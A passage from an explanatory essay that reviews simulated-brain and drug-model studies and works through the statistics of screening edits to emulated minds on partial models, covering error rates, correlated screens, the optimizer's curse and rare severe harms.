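The calculation starts at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. Laboratory tests measure how tightly a drug binds to each type of receptor. Brain scans measure how much of a radioactive tracer the drug displaces from D2 receptors in people, and the model uses this to calculate the drug's concentration at the synapse. It can then estimate the drug's effect on 27 targets, including receptors for dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and glutamate.

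The model applies these effects to two simulated circuits. The circuit for symptoms centres on a neuron in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, which receives signals from the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. To represent schizophrenia, the modellers changed the circuit to match findings in patients, such as the release of about twice the normal amount of dopamine. The neuron fires 199 times in 21 seconds on placebo and 286 times on 10 mg of olanzapine, a widely used antipsychotic. A fitted line converts the count of 286 into an improvement of 24.0 PANSS points, and real trials had found 22.7.

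The second circuit combines a similar neuron from the dorsal striatum, which helps control movement, with a neuron in the motor cortex. It predicts how many patients will need medicine for the stiffness, tremor and slowness that antipsychotics can cause.

Geerts and colleagues adjusted ten parameters of the symptom circuit to fit the 43 average improvements. Their full calibration data covered 24 antipsychotics. The fitted model explained 59% of the variation. Some of that fit comes simply from having ten parameters to adjust, because an ordinary regression with ten adjustable coefficients would explain about a quarter of the variation in 43 random numbers. On two other collections of trials, the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.20 and 0.56, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for D2 occupancy alone.

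The first experimental drug, JNJ37822681 (JNJ), came from Johnson & Johnson. It binds weakly to D2 receptors and detaches quickly, and its developers hoped it would treat psychosis with fewer movement problems. The second, ocaperidone, binds tightly to D2 and to several other receptors, including the serotonin 2A receptor. The table compares the forecasts with the results of two trials that tested the new drugs against olanzapine.

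| | Improvement in PANSS: forecast | Improvement in PANSS: actual | Movement problems: forecast | Movement problems: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1: placebo | 1.7 | 6.4 | 16% | 3% |
| Trial 1: JNJ, highest dose | 19.4 | 20 | 29% | 19% |
| Trial 1: olanzapine | 23.7 | 22.9 | 23% | 3% |
| Trial 2: ocaperidone | 15.1 | 23.1 | 23.5% | 44% |
| Trial 2: olanzapine | 22.1 | 24.9 | 23% | 23.5% |

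In the first trial, the model's forecasts for the two drugs were within a point of the actual improvement. But it underestimated the placebo response by almost 5 points, so it overestimated the drugs' benefit over placebo by about 30% (17.7 points instead of 13.6 for JNJ, and 22.0 instead of 16.5 for olanzapine). It probably predicted the total improvement on each drug accurately because the improvements used for calibration already included patients' response to being in a trial.

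The model also correctly ranked JNJ below olanzapine. This is weak evidence, because the trial found no statistically significant difference between the two drugs and guessing would have given the right order half the time.

The forecast of movement problems is more impressive. The model's percentages can't be compared with the first trial's, because the model predicts how many patients need medicine for these problems, while the trial counted how many reported them. But the model ranked all three doses of JNJ as worse than olanzapine, the opposite of what the developers had hoped. The trial found the same ranking, with a statistically significant difference at the two higher doses. In the model, the difference arises because JNJ barely affects serotonin 2A receptors, and blocking these in the motor cortex offsets some of the harm from blocking D2.

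A much simpler method would have given the same warning, though without the possible explanation that the circuit model supplied. Geerts and colleagues also ran a regression on how fully each drug occupied each receptor, and it predicted movement problems in 34% to 45% of patients on JNJ and 20% of those on olanzapine.

The model's predictions for ocaperidone were less accurate. It came close in a separate trial against placebo, predicting a benefit of 13.7 points when the actual benefit was 12.4. In the trial against olanzapine, it predicted that ocaperidone would do 7 points worse, but the actual gap was less than 2. It also predicted that the two drugs would cause movement problems equally often, but ocaperidone caused them nearly twice as often. For anyone screening for harm, this last error is the most serious in the study, because a screen based on the model would have passed the drug.

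Geerts and colleagues suggest that ocaperidone may build up in the brain with daily use, whereas the scans followed a single dose. When they assumed that the drug occupied 90% of D2 receptors instead of 69%, the forecast of movement problems rose to 32%, still well below 44%. They had also used binding data from rodent receptors, and they had assumed that the drug had no effect on any receptor for which they had no data, an assumption that will tend to make a screen miss harms.

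Several of the authors had a commercial interest in the result, including staff of In Silico Biosciences, which develops such models, and of Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Janssen. Blinding prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the results, but they could still choose how to describe the outcome. They write in the abstract that the model correctly predicted ocaperidone's performance relative to olanzapine, but in the discussion they write that it didn't.

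They also point out that the model would have flagged JNJ, which had passed its animal tests. But ocaperidone had passed them too, and the model failed to predict that drug's main problem. Two drugs that both passed animal testing can't show whether the model or animal testing is better at catching bad drugs.

### Searching 1,500 virtual medicines

Siekmeier and vanMaanen used simulation to look for treatments that might not exist yet. They modelled a small piece of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, with 160 excitatory and 80 inhibitory neurons. Their endpoint was a brain rhythm. When people hear 40 clicks a second, their brain activity tends to follow at 40 Hz. In the study that Siekmeier and vanMaanen used as their target, this response was about 26% weaker in people with schizophrenia. Their responses to 20 or 30 clicks a second are usually normal.

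They first had to simulate the illness in the model. They tried 910 combinations of three kinds of abnormality that other researchers had reported in patients' brains, and two combinations weakened the 40 Hz response by roughly the right amount. In the first, NMDA receptors (which respond to glutamate) conducted 30% less current, and the excitatory neurons had 30% fewer spines, the tiny bumps on which they receive signals. The second had a larger NMDA deficit and disturbed inhibition as well.

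They then tried 1,500 virtual medicines on the first version of the illness. Each was a different combination of five changes to the model, such as a stronger NMDA current. A medicine scored 1 if it fully restored the healthy 40 Hz response, and 0 if it pushed the response at 20 or 30 Hz more than 10% away from normal. Only 97 scored above zero, and 24 scored at least 0.9. More than 60% of these 24 made the current through AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, fade faster than normal. This change worked especially well when combined with stronger signals from calretinin cells, inhibitory neurons that act on other inhibitory neurons.

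In 2013, Siekmeier and vanMaanen knew of no drug that specifically did either of these things, so they had no patient results to compare with the treatments that worked best in the model. They did check that three kinds of drug that don't treat schizophrenia also failed in the model: phenytoin (for epilepsy), nifedipine (for high blood pressure) and ampakines, which strengthen or prolong AMPA currents and had disappointing results in patient trials.

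Siekmeier and vanMaanen call this a low bar, and a rough calculation supports them. The model gave 94% of the virtual medicines a score of zero, so three picked at random would all have scored zero about 82% of the time. Testing the model on a drug that clearly works would have been more informative. The closest they came was MK-0777, an experimental drug that enhances certain inhibitory signals. It slightly raised the 40 Hz response in the model, and similar rhythms rose in patients, but not by a statistically significant amount.

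Both versions of the illness weaken the 40 Hz response, but in the first the excitatory neurons tend to skip every other beat, while in the second their activity is lower throughout. A drug that corrects the first might do nothing for the second, just as one drug affected virtual patients A and B differently even though their baselines matched.

The simulation therefore produced candidates but didn't predict what they would do for a patient. To predict that, Siekmeier and vanMaanen would have needed a way to convert changes in the 40 Hz rhythm into changes in symptoms, and they acknowledge that a weak rhythm isn't a classical symptom of schizophrenia. Candidates are still useful to a drug company, which can test them in the laboratory and drop most of them before anyone takes one. The operator of an emulated brain could make the changes without a drug, and would have 24 high-scoring edits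 to choose from but no evidence of how any of them would feel.

### Switching a fly's neurons on and off

The closest existing test of brain edits used a simulated fruit fly brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons from the wiring map of an adult fly's central brain. They activated or silenced chosen simulated neurons and compared the effects with experiments on living flies.

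The model treats every neuron in the same simple way. Its voltage v changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), T is 20 milliseconds, and g represents recent input. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 mV for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one, and this effect fades within milliseconds. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV. Starting from rest, a single incoming spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire, so most neurons fire only when many spikes add up.

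The 0.275 mV is the only free parameter in Shiu and colleagues' model. The wiring comes from electron microscope images, and the other values come from earlier studies. The wiring matters. When the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) responded in every simulation with the real map, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths.

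In the largest experiment, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. In living flies, they did this by genetically changing the chosen neurons to respond to light, then watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types (95%). Predicting no proboscis movement for every type would have been correct for 92 (87%), so sensitivity and specificity are more useful here than accuracy. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis (71% sensitivity) and 91 of the 92 that don't (99% specificity). When the team simulated stronger stimulation, the model produced five more false positives.

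Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 types, where "no movement" was usually the right answer, 84% did. Earlier experiments had already established some of the predicted results, so not all the predictions count as forecasts.

Other predictions were new, and one contradicted earlier work suggesting that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. The team also tested how silencing different types of neurons affected the response to water. The model was right about five of the six types it predicted were necessary for that response, and about four of the five it predicted were unnecessary.

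All the predictions concern two behaviours, grooming the antennae and extending the proboscis in response to tastes. Both are quick reactions to a known stimulus, and Shiu and colleagues chose them partly because other researchers had already studied their circuits closely. The results don't show how well the model would predict slower changes, such as a fly becoming more cautious over several days.

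Every neuron in the model stays silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect, because there is no activity to suppress. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because it silences a second inhibitory neuron that normally holds the movement back. The model misses this effect. It also misses the role of Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that can act over longer distances than an ordinary synapse.

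The model also leaves out electrical connections between neurons, differences in their shape and receptors, and internal states such as hunger. Many of these omissions would matter for an edit meant to reduce anxiety. For example, weakening the inhibition of a resting neuron would change nothing in this model, even if it had a large effect in a real brain.

### Simulated human brains compared with patients

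Recent models of human brains contain much less detail. They usually represent the brain as 90 to 170 regions, each treated as a single unit, and are fitted to one person's scans. *Predicting Neuromodulation Outcome for Parkinson's Disease with Generative Virtual Brain Model*, a preprint by Du, Li and colleagues (2026), compares predictions from such models with how patients responded to treatment.

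Du and colleagues trained a neural network on scans of 2,707 people, then tuned a copy to each of 106 patients with Parkinson's disease before treatment. Of these, 55 received deep brain stimulation through implanted electrodes, and 51 received temporal interference, which sends currents into the brain from outside the skull. The tuned copies closely reproduced which regions of each patient's brain tended to be active together. Du and colleagues then measured how far each patient's simulated activity was from that of a healthy brain, and trained a classifier to predict from this distance which patients would benefit.

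Patients counted as benefiting from deep brain stimulation if they improved by at least 25% on a scale of movement symptoms. The classifier, tested on patients left out of its training, was right about 84% of the time for both treatments, compared with 73% to 75% for the best rival method. Of the patients it predicted would benefit from deep brain stimulation, 92% did. Du and colleagues say that 60% to 70% of carefully selected candidates normally benefit, so predictions this accurate could spare some people brain surgery that wouldn't help them.

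The further tests were small, with 14 patients at another hospital and 11 followed prospectively. Even correct predictions for all 11 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%. The method also uses data from people who have already had the treatment to link brain activity to benefit. It could therefore help doctors choose who should receive an established therapy, but it couldn't predict the effects of an untried one.

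Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics*, tried to predict whether an untested treatment, LSD or psilocybin, might help people who are unresponsive or only minimally conscious after a severe brain injury. These patients can't consent to a drug that may profoundly alter their experience, and this difficulty with consent is also a reason to test brain edits on models first. The researchers fitted models to healthy volunteers who had taken each drug or a placebo, calculated how each drug changed the models' parameters, and made the same changes in models of 46 patients.

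Both virtual drugs made the patients' simulated brain activity more sensitive to disturbance, which Alnagger and colleagues associate with a healthier and more conscious brain. But none of the patients took either drug, so this prediction is untested, and it assumes that an injured brain reacts as a healthy one does. Sensitivity is also a doubtful endpoint because, in the individual models, it did not differ significantly between minimally conscious patients and healthy people. A higher value might therefore not mean much for a minimally conscious patient.

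Other studies test parts of this chain. Takahashi, Soda and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin Brain*, use a brain scan taken at rest to predict how a person will behave in emotional and cognitive tasks. The preprint version, *Digital Twin Brain Generating Multitask Behavior from Individual Connectome*, reports predicting the choices of 228 people with over 90% accuracy. It also identifies connections that might be worth changing, but accurate predictions for unaltered brains don't show that the model would be accurate after such a change. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing simulated responses with scans of people who had taken drugs, and it also reports predicting how symptoms would develop over time. Agreement with the scans supports the model's account of brain activity, but it doesn't show whether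 the people who took the drugs felt better.

In Alzheimer's trials, researchers mostly use simulated patients for prognostic adjustment, as in PROCOVA. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, companies' own reanalyses suggest that this reduces the number of participants needed by about 9% to 15%. An independent method that finds the most similar past patients did about as well, so the reduction may not depend on a sophisticated model.

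The European project Virtual Brain Twin aims to help doctors choose treatments for schizophrenia by trying them on a model of each patient's brain. It has no patient results yet. CORDIS's *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, the project's official report for January 2024 to June 2025, describes new models, new software and preparations for trials. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that runs the simulations, expects a trial in Marseille and Munich to begin in early 2027. Similar models that help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures are further along, and results from a 400-patient French trial are being analyzed.

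### Outcomes that remain untested

These studies successfully predicted reflexes in flies, patterns of activity in human brain scans, average symptom scores for drugs that resemble existing ones, and who would respond to an established treatment. None predicted what a particular person would report after a specific change to their brain and then checked the answer. They also didn't test predictions of panic, lost memories or personality changes, which are among the harms that a screen for brain edits would most need to catch. The trials that Geerts and colleagues used lasted 12 weeks at most, so they provide little evidence about slow adaptation.

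Geerts and colleagues' model predicts akathisia, a distressing restlessness that antipsychotics can cause, much less well than it predicts stiffness and tremor. Patients experience akathisia largely as a feeling, and the researchers suggest that it may have more in common with anxiety than with movement disorders, and that its causes may lie partly outside the circuit they simulated. A partial model built to test an edit for anxiety would need to include those causes, which aren't yet known.

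## What a filter's error rates imply

Nobody has measured how often a partial brain model would catch a harmful edit, so any error rates for such a screen are illustrative assumptions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate edits would harm an emulation, and that the screen has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, somewhat worse than the arrhythmia models achieved on well-known drugs. The screen catches 170 of the harmful edits and lets 30 through, along with 640 of the 800 harmless ones. The share of harmful edits falls from 20% of all candidates to 4.5% of those that pass (30 of 670).

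The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds of harm after the screen = odds before × (1 − sensitivity)/specificity

Here the odds that an edit is harmful fall from 200/800 = 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.15/0.80 = 0.047. If half the candidates were harmful, the same screen would leave 75 harmful edits among 475, or 16%. If only 2% were, it would leave 3 among 787, or 0.4%. Operators therefore can't judge a screen only by the outcomes of the edits that pass it, because a screen that rejected edits at random would have the same record if 4.5% of the candidates were harmful.

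Higher sensitivity helps more than higher specificity. Raising sensitivity to 0.95 reduces the number of harmful edits that pass from 30 to 10. Raising specificity to 0.90 leaves all 30 and lowers their share of the edits that pass only to 4%, because 80 more harmless edits pass. At a 4.5% risk per edit, an operator who tries ten of the 670 edits, each on a separate copy, has about a 37% chance of harming at least one copy.

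### When two screens share blind spots

A second screen with the same assumed rates could remove most of the remaining harm or none of it.

| | Harmful edits left | Harmless edits left | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one screen | 30 | 640 | 4.5% |
| After a second screen with independent errors | 4.5 | 512 | 0.9% |
| After a second screen with identical errors | 30 | 640 | 4.5% |
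| After a second screen with the same misses but different false alarms | 30 | 512 | 5.5% |

In the last row, the second screen makes the remaining edits riskier on average because it rejects only harmless ones. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of drug research. Adding a second test lowered the share of good drugs among those selected if its results correlated strongly with the first test's but only weakly with success in people.

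Real screens probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 20 of the 200 harmful edits act through something that every available partial model leaves out, such as a neuropeptide, and each model also misses 10 of the other 180 by chance. Each model's sensitivity is again 0.85. Adding a second model cuts the 30 misses to about 21, but adding more of these models can't cut them below 20.

Drug chemists have measured how much different models' errors overlap. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used X-rays to find where 489 molecules sit in a pocket of a coronavirus protein. They compared these positions with predictions from three AI systems and from a docking program, which uses simplified physics to calculate how well a molecule fits. The errors of two of the AI systems, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, had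 a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between AlphaFold 3's errors and the docking program's was 0.45, still far from independence, perhaps because some molecules are hard for any method. When AlphaFold 3 was badly wrong, the other methods usually were too. All four misplaced one flexible molecule, and AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 both gave their wrong answers high confidence scores.

A second method can still be very useful if it works differently enough from the first. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with 128 molecules that a docking program had ranked very highly as inhibitors of a bacterial enzyme. They rescored the molecules with a method that treats the surrounding water differently, and it marked 39 as suspicious. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), the team then made and tested all 128. None of the 39 worked, while 51 of the other 89 did. The second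 method flagged 39 of the 77 inactive molecules, about half, without rejecting any active ones.

A second filter with independent errors also has to predict well. Kim and colleagues tried using AlphaFold 3's confidence scores to separate active from inactive molecules in earlier docking results. For one receptor, the area under the curve was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison favored docking, which had selected most of these molecules. Even so, a second model of the brain would have to predict harm well and make different errors from the first.

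### A better model or a longer list

Operators also want edits that work. Suppose that predicted and true benefits are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r. An edit whose prediction is z standard deviations above average then has an expected true benefit r·z standard deviations above average. If an operator picks the edit with the highest prediction out of N,

expected true benefit = r · m(N)

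where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the result in standard deviations of true benefit, for two assumed correlations.

| Candidates | m(N) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |

Searching 1,000 edits with the weaker model is therefore only slightly better than searching 10 with the stronger one (an expected benefit of 0.97 against 0.92). Someone with 1,000 candidates and a model with r = 0.3 could increase the expected benefit to 1.16 by finding 9,000 more candidates, or to 1.30 by raising r to 0.4.

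Scannell and Bosley call this correlation predictive validity, meaning how closely a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking by eventual outcome if samples were large enough for chance not to matter. They judged each search by the share of selected candidates that would succeed. When good candidates were rare, raising r by 0.1 often increased this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When r was very low, even a search thousands of times larger hardly helped.

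Combining several weak tests was also a poor substitute for one good test. In one comparison, each test passed the top tenth of candidates. Finding one good candidate meant examining 14 with a single test at r = 0.9, 33 with two tests at r = 0.7, and 70 with three at r = 0.6. The single test also selected a higher share of good candidates.

The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory methods became enormously faster. To explain this, Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive disease models led to good drugs and then fell out of use because those diseases no longer needed new drugs, which left researchers with the less predictive models. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give antibacterial drugs as an example in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Around 1930, tests of a few hundred compounds in living animals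 were more productive than searches of about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. This fits the theory, but nobody measured r in either period, and the easiest antibiotics to find may simply have been found first. Drug Target Review cites Vertex, Regeneron and AstraZeneca as companies that have done well by choosing better models, but these examples are weaker support because writers tend to pick them after the companies have succeeded.

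Newer docking studies show that screening more molecules can also help. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a search of 2.6 billion molecules produced more potent drug candidates than a search of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other studies with similar results. These results are compatible with the formula, which predicts some gain from a larger N whenever r is above zero. But the formula assumes that the model's errors are normally distributed, and very large searches tend to turn up errors that don't fit that distribution.

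### Why the top prediction contains so much error

The top-ranked edit in a large search usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model overestimates its benefit. Suppose true benefits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and each prediction equals the true benefit plus an independent error. If the correlation r between predicted and true benefits is 0.3, the errors must have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The top-ranked of 1,000 edits then has an average predicted benefit of 10.8 points and an average true benefit of 0.97, so about 91% of the prediction is error. The top-ranked of 10 edits at r = 0.6 has a much lower average predicted benefit, 2.6 points, but nearly the same average true benefit, 0.92.

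*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an average disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average of 0.54 when the true values are 1 unit apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. They had originally published 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error.

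Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the choice itself may be good, but it is a mistake to believe its estimated value. If every prediction is equally reliable, the operator can correct the estimates by shrinking them all towards the average by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The ranking does change if some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose 500 candidates are mild edits, for which the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and 500 are drastic edits, for which it is 3 points. The best-looking drastic edit will have a predicted benefit of about 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the best-looking mild one, so a drastic edit will nearly always win. But the drastic edit's expected true benefit is only 0.96 points, compared with 2.15 for the mild one. An operator should divide the mild predictions by 2 and the drastic ones by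 10 before comparing them. Each divisor is the variance of the predictions over the variance of the true benefits, which is 1 here, so the divisors are 1 + 1² and 1 + 3². Without this correction, the search favours the edits whose effects the model predicts least accurately, and these may also be the most dangerous.

Some errors are much larger than a normal distribution would predict. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) describes molecules that "cheat" a docking program, scoring well only because of gaps in its scoring rules. When researchers docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, which gave them falsely good scores. Beyond the top 100,000, such errors almost disappeared. Ordinary control tests miss these errors because they are rare. They also differ from one protein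 to the next, so fixing one doesn't prevent others.

The same problem could reverse the comparison between the two searches for edits, because a longer list can make the final choice worse. Suppose one edit in 1,000 exploits a gap in the model, outranks every ordinary edit and has no real benefit on average. A list of 10 has a 1% chance of containing such an edit, so the expected benefit from the stronger model hardly changes, at 0.91. A list of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and the expected benefit from the weaker model falls from 0.97 to 0.36. With 10,000 candidates, the benefit would be practically zero.

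### Held-out models and repeated tests

One way to reduce this bias is to search with one model and check the winners with another. In the example with 1,000 normally distributed edits, the first model predicts 10.8 points for the winner. A second model of the same quality, with independent errors, would predict 0.97 points on average, because nobody picked the edit for its score on that model. But a single prediction from the second model could easily be wrong by 3 points in either direction.

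Averaging several models before choosing gives a better ranking. If four models each have r = 0.3 and their errors are independent, their average has r = 0.53, and the expected benefit of the best-looking of 1,000 edits rises from 0.97 to 1.73. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it rises only to 1.20, and adding more such models could never raise it above 1.32. Running one model repeatedly, like enlarging a virtual cohort, removes only the errors due to chance.

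Lyu and colleagues also suggest taking some candidates from further down the list. They simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to the top million. In large searches, this reduced the share of cheating molecules among those picked from 100% to between 25% and 50%. This sacrifices little benefit when many candidates have similar scores, as they do when docking a billion molecules. With only 1,000 edits, an operator would probably lose more real benefit.

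A held-out model also stops being held out once people use it to guide their changes. Suppose engineers keep adjusting a harmful edit and resubmitting it until it passes. If each version is still harmful and has an independent 15% chance of passing, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten versions passes, so the screen's sensitivity falls from 0.85 for a single version to 0.20 for the whole process. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* that developers of docking programs can become falsely confident in a similar way, by tuning the programs too closely to a benchmark. Operators could limit this risk by recording every submission and keeping at least one model for a single final test.

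### What it takes to prove a high sensitivity

So far the sensitivity has been an assumption. To measure it, researchers need edits that they already know are harmful and that they did not use to build the screen. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 99%. If it were exactly 99%, the chance of catching all of n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This has to be no more than 5%, so

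n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

and they need 299 known-harmful cases, with every one caught. If the screen misses one, they need 473 in total.

| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Known-harmful cases, all caught |
|---|---|
| Above 85% | 19 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 |

Even if CiPA's heart model had caught all 11 of the riskier drugs in its final test, that would have shown only that its sensitivity was above 76%.

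A good screen can also fail this test. A screen with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases, so researchers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a much better screen or a larger test that allows some misses.

The cases must also be varied. If the 299 are small variations on ten edits, they provide little more evidence than ten cases would. If they all cause panic, they don't show whether the screen catches memory loss. Demonstrating 99% sensitivity separately for ten kinds of harm would take 2,990 cases. Obtaining them also raises an ethical problem, because someone has to find out that each edit is harmful.

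Ordinary use won't provide the missing data, because operators wouldn't run the edits the screen rejects and would discover that it had missed a harmful edit only after the edit harmed an emulation. They could mix known-harmful edits into each batch to see whether the screen catches them. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* shows why this is useful. Two standard checks in that study failed to pick out compounds already known to work, and researchers often don't notice such failures because they leave the known compounds out of the search.

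### A separate rule for rare and severe harms

Screening edits by their average effect can miss a rare, severe harm. Suppose an edit reduces anxiety by 5 points in 999 of 1,000 virtual brains and causes unbearable panic in the other. If the scale can record a worsening of at most 50 points, the average improvement is still (999 × 5 − 50)/1000 ≈ 4.95 points. That is almost the same as for an edit that improves every brain by 5 points, and it would rank above a safe edit that improves every brain by 4.

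Operators therefore need to check for severe harm separately, looking at the worst results as well as the average, and shouldn't let a large benefit elsewhere offset it. They also need to set a maximum acceptable risk. If they consider severe suffering 1,000 times as bad as losing a useful edit, they should reject any edit with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of causing such suffering.

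If 10 of the 200 harmful edits caused severe suffering, the original screen would not meet this standard. With a sensitivity of 0.85 for these edits too, it would let through 1.5 on average, or 0.22% of the 670 edits that pass. To get below 0.1%, it would need to catch at least 93% of severe cases, and proving that it does would take 44 known severe cases, all caught. An overall sensitivity of 0.85 or even 0.95 doesn't guarantee that rate, because a screen could catch 190 of the 200 harmful edits and still miss all 10 severe ones.

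A stricter threshold for signs of severe harm would catch more of the edits that cause it. If it reduced specificity from 0.80 to 0.50, the filter would reject another 240 of the 800 harmless edits, which may be acceptable when 400 remain. But a stricter threshold won't help if the harm arises in a region that the partial model leaves out.

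## Applying the method to edits of emulated minds

No published work appears to propose screening brain edits on partial models before trying them on a whole emulation. The closest is *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), in which Shulman imagines experimenters changing an emulation's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, then deleting the copies that turn out badly. Every edit would be tested on a whole mind, and Shulman expects most altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill and a few to be more productive.

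Koene (2011), a neuroscientist at Carboncopies, writes that access to every operation of a mind would allow "gradual and tentative modifications", but doesn't mention screening them first. Asimov Press suggests that researchers run some experiments on brain models first, for instance in mental health research, but before trying them in living brains rather than in emulated minds. The case for screening edits on partial models is therefore inferred from medicine, and nobody has tried any step of such a screen on an emulated mind.

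If Shulman is right that most alterations do harm, most of the edits entering the screen would be harmful. If 80% of candidates were harmful, 43% of the edits that passed the illustrative screen from the previous section would still be harmful. Brains cope well with some injuries, and children can recover much of their function after losing a whole hemisphere, but many edits would be unlike anything brains evolved to handle. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, likewise assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would be useful, because brains would still be poorly understood.

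### What would be easier than in medicine

A virtual patient in medicine approximates a living one, and its builders have to guess many of its parameters. An emulated patient, by contrast, is already software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the work of building an emulation into scanning, which maps how a particular brain's neurons connect, and functionalization, which finds the rules by which neurons compute and change. A working emulation needs both, so its operators could read every connection strength and every rule.

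Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that people could copy a brain without understanding why it is organised as it is. For example, an operator could list all the connections in an amygdala without knowing which ones cause a fear of dogs.

Operators could also apply an edit exactly. Torcetrapib affected the hormone aldosterone as well as its intended target, but an instruction to multiply two million connection strengths by 0.7 changes only those numbers. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that an operator could replace all neurons of one type with another version, region by region, while the emulation runs. The edit may have surprising effects elsewhere, but the operator would know what they had changed.

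An unedited copy is a better control for an edited one than any human trial has, because the two start with the same memories and synapses apart from the edit, but the match doesn't last. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, and that emulations may diverge through noise or chaos while each still behaves plausibly for the original person. A difference of a trillionth of a millivolt that doubled every tenth of a second would exceed one millivolt after four seconds. From then on, the copies might think different thoughts for reasons that have little to do with the edit. Operators could measure this divergence with a sham edit, such as a tiny change to one synapse. If the edited copies differ from the unedited ones no more than the sham-edited copies do, the edit has had no detectable effect. This comparison takes many runs, which is harmless on a partial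 model that can't suffer, but each run of a whole emulation adds a subject who might.

The largest advantage may be that operators can cut a partial model out of the emulation itself. Its equations and parameters would exactly match the patient's, which is not possible for a model of a heart or liver. All the error would come from the boundary, where the partial model is cut off from the rest of the brain. Operators could record the signals that enter the region in the whole emulation and replay them to the partial model, but these signals would be wrong once the edit changed the region's output.

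A simple equation shows how large this error can be. Let a region's activity be

a = w(s + f·a)

where s is a signal from the senses, w is the strength of the region's inputs, and f is the feedback that the rest of the brain returns for each unit of activity. Solving for a gives w·s/(1 − w·f). The table uses s = 10 and an edit that lowers w from 1 to 0.7.

| Feedback from the rest of the brain | Before the edit | After: cut model with recorded signals | After: whole emulation |
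|---|---|---|---|
| Dampens activity (f = −0.5) | 6.7 | 4.7 (−30%) | 5.2 (−22%) |
| None (f = 0) | 10 | 7 (−30%) | 7 (−30%) |
| Amplifies activity (f = 0.5) | 20 | 14 (−30%) | 10.8 (−46%) |

In all three rows, the cut model matches the unedited region perfectly and predicts a 30% fall. Its perfect match before the edit is therefore no evidence that its prediction will be right. Cutting out a larger piece that includes more of the feedback reduces the error, but that piece is also more like a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether anyone can usefully isolate regions such as the cortex or cerebellum.

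### What would be harder

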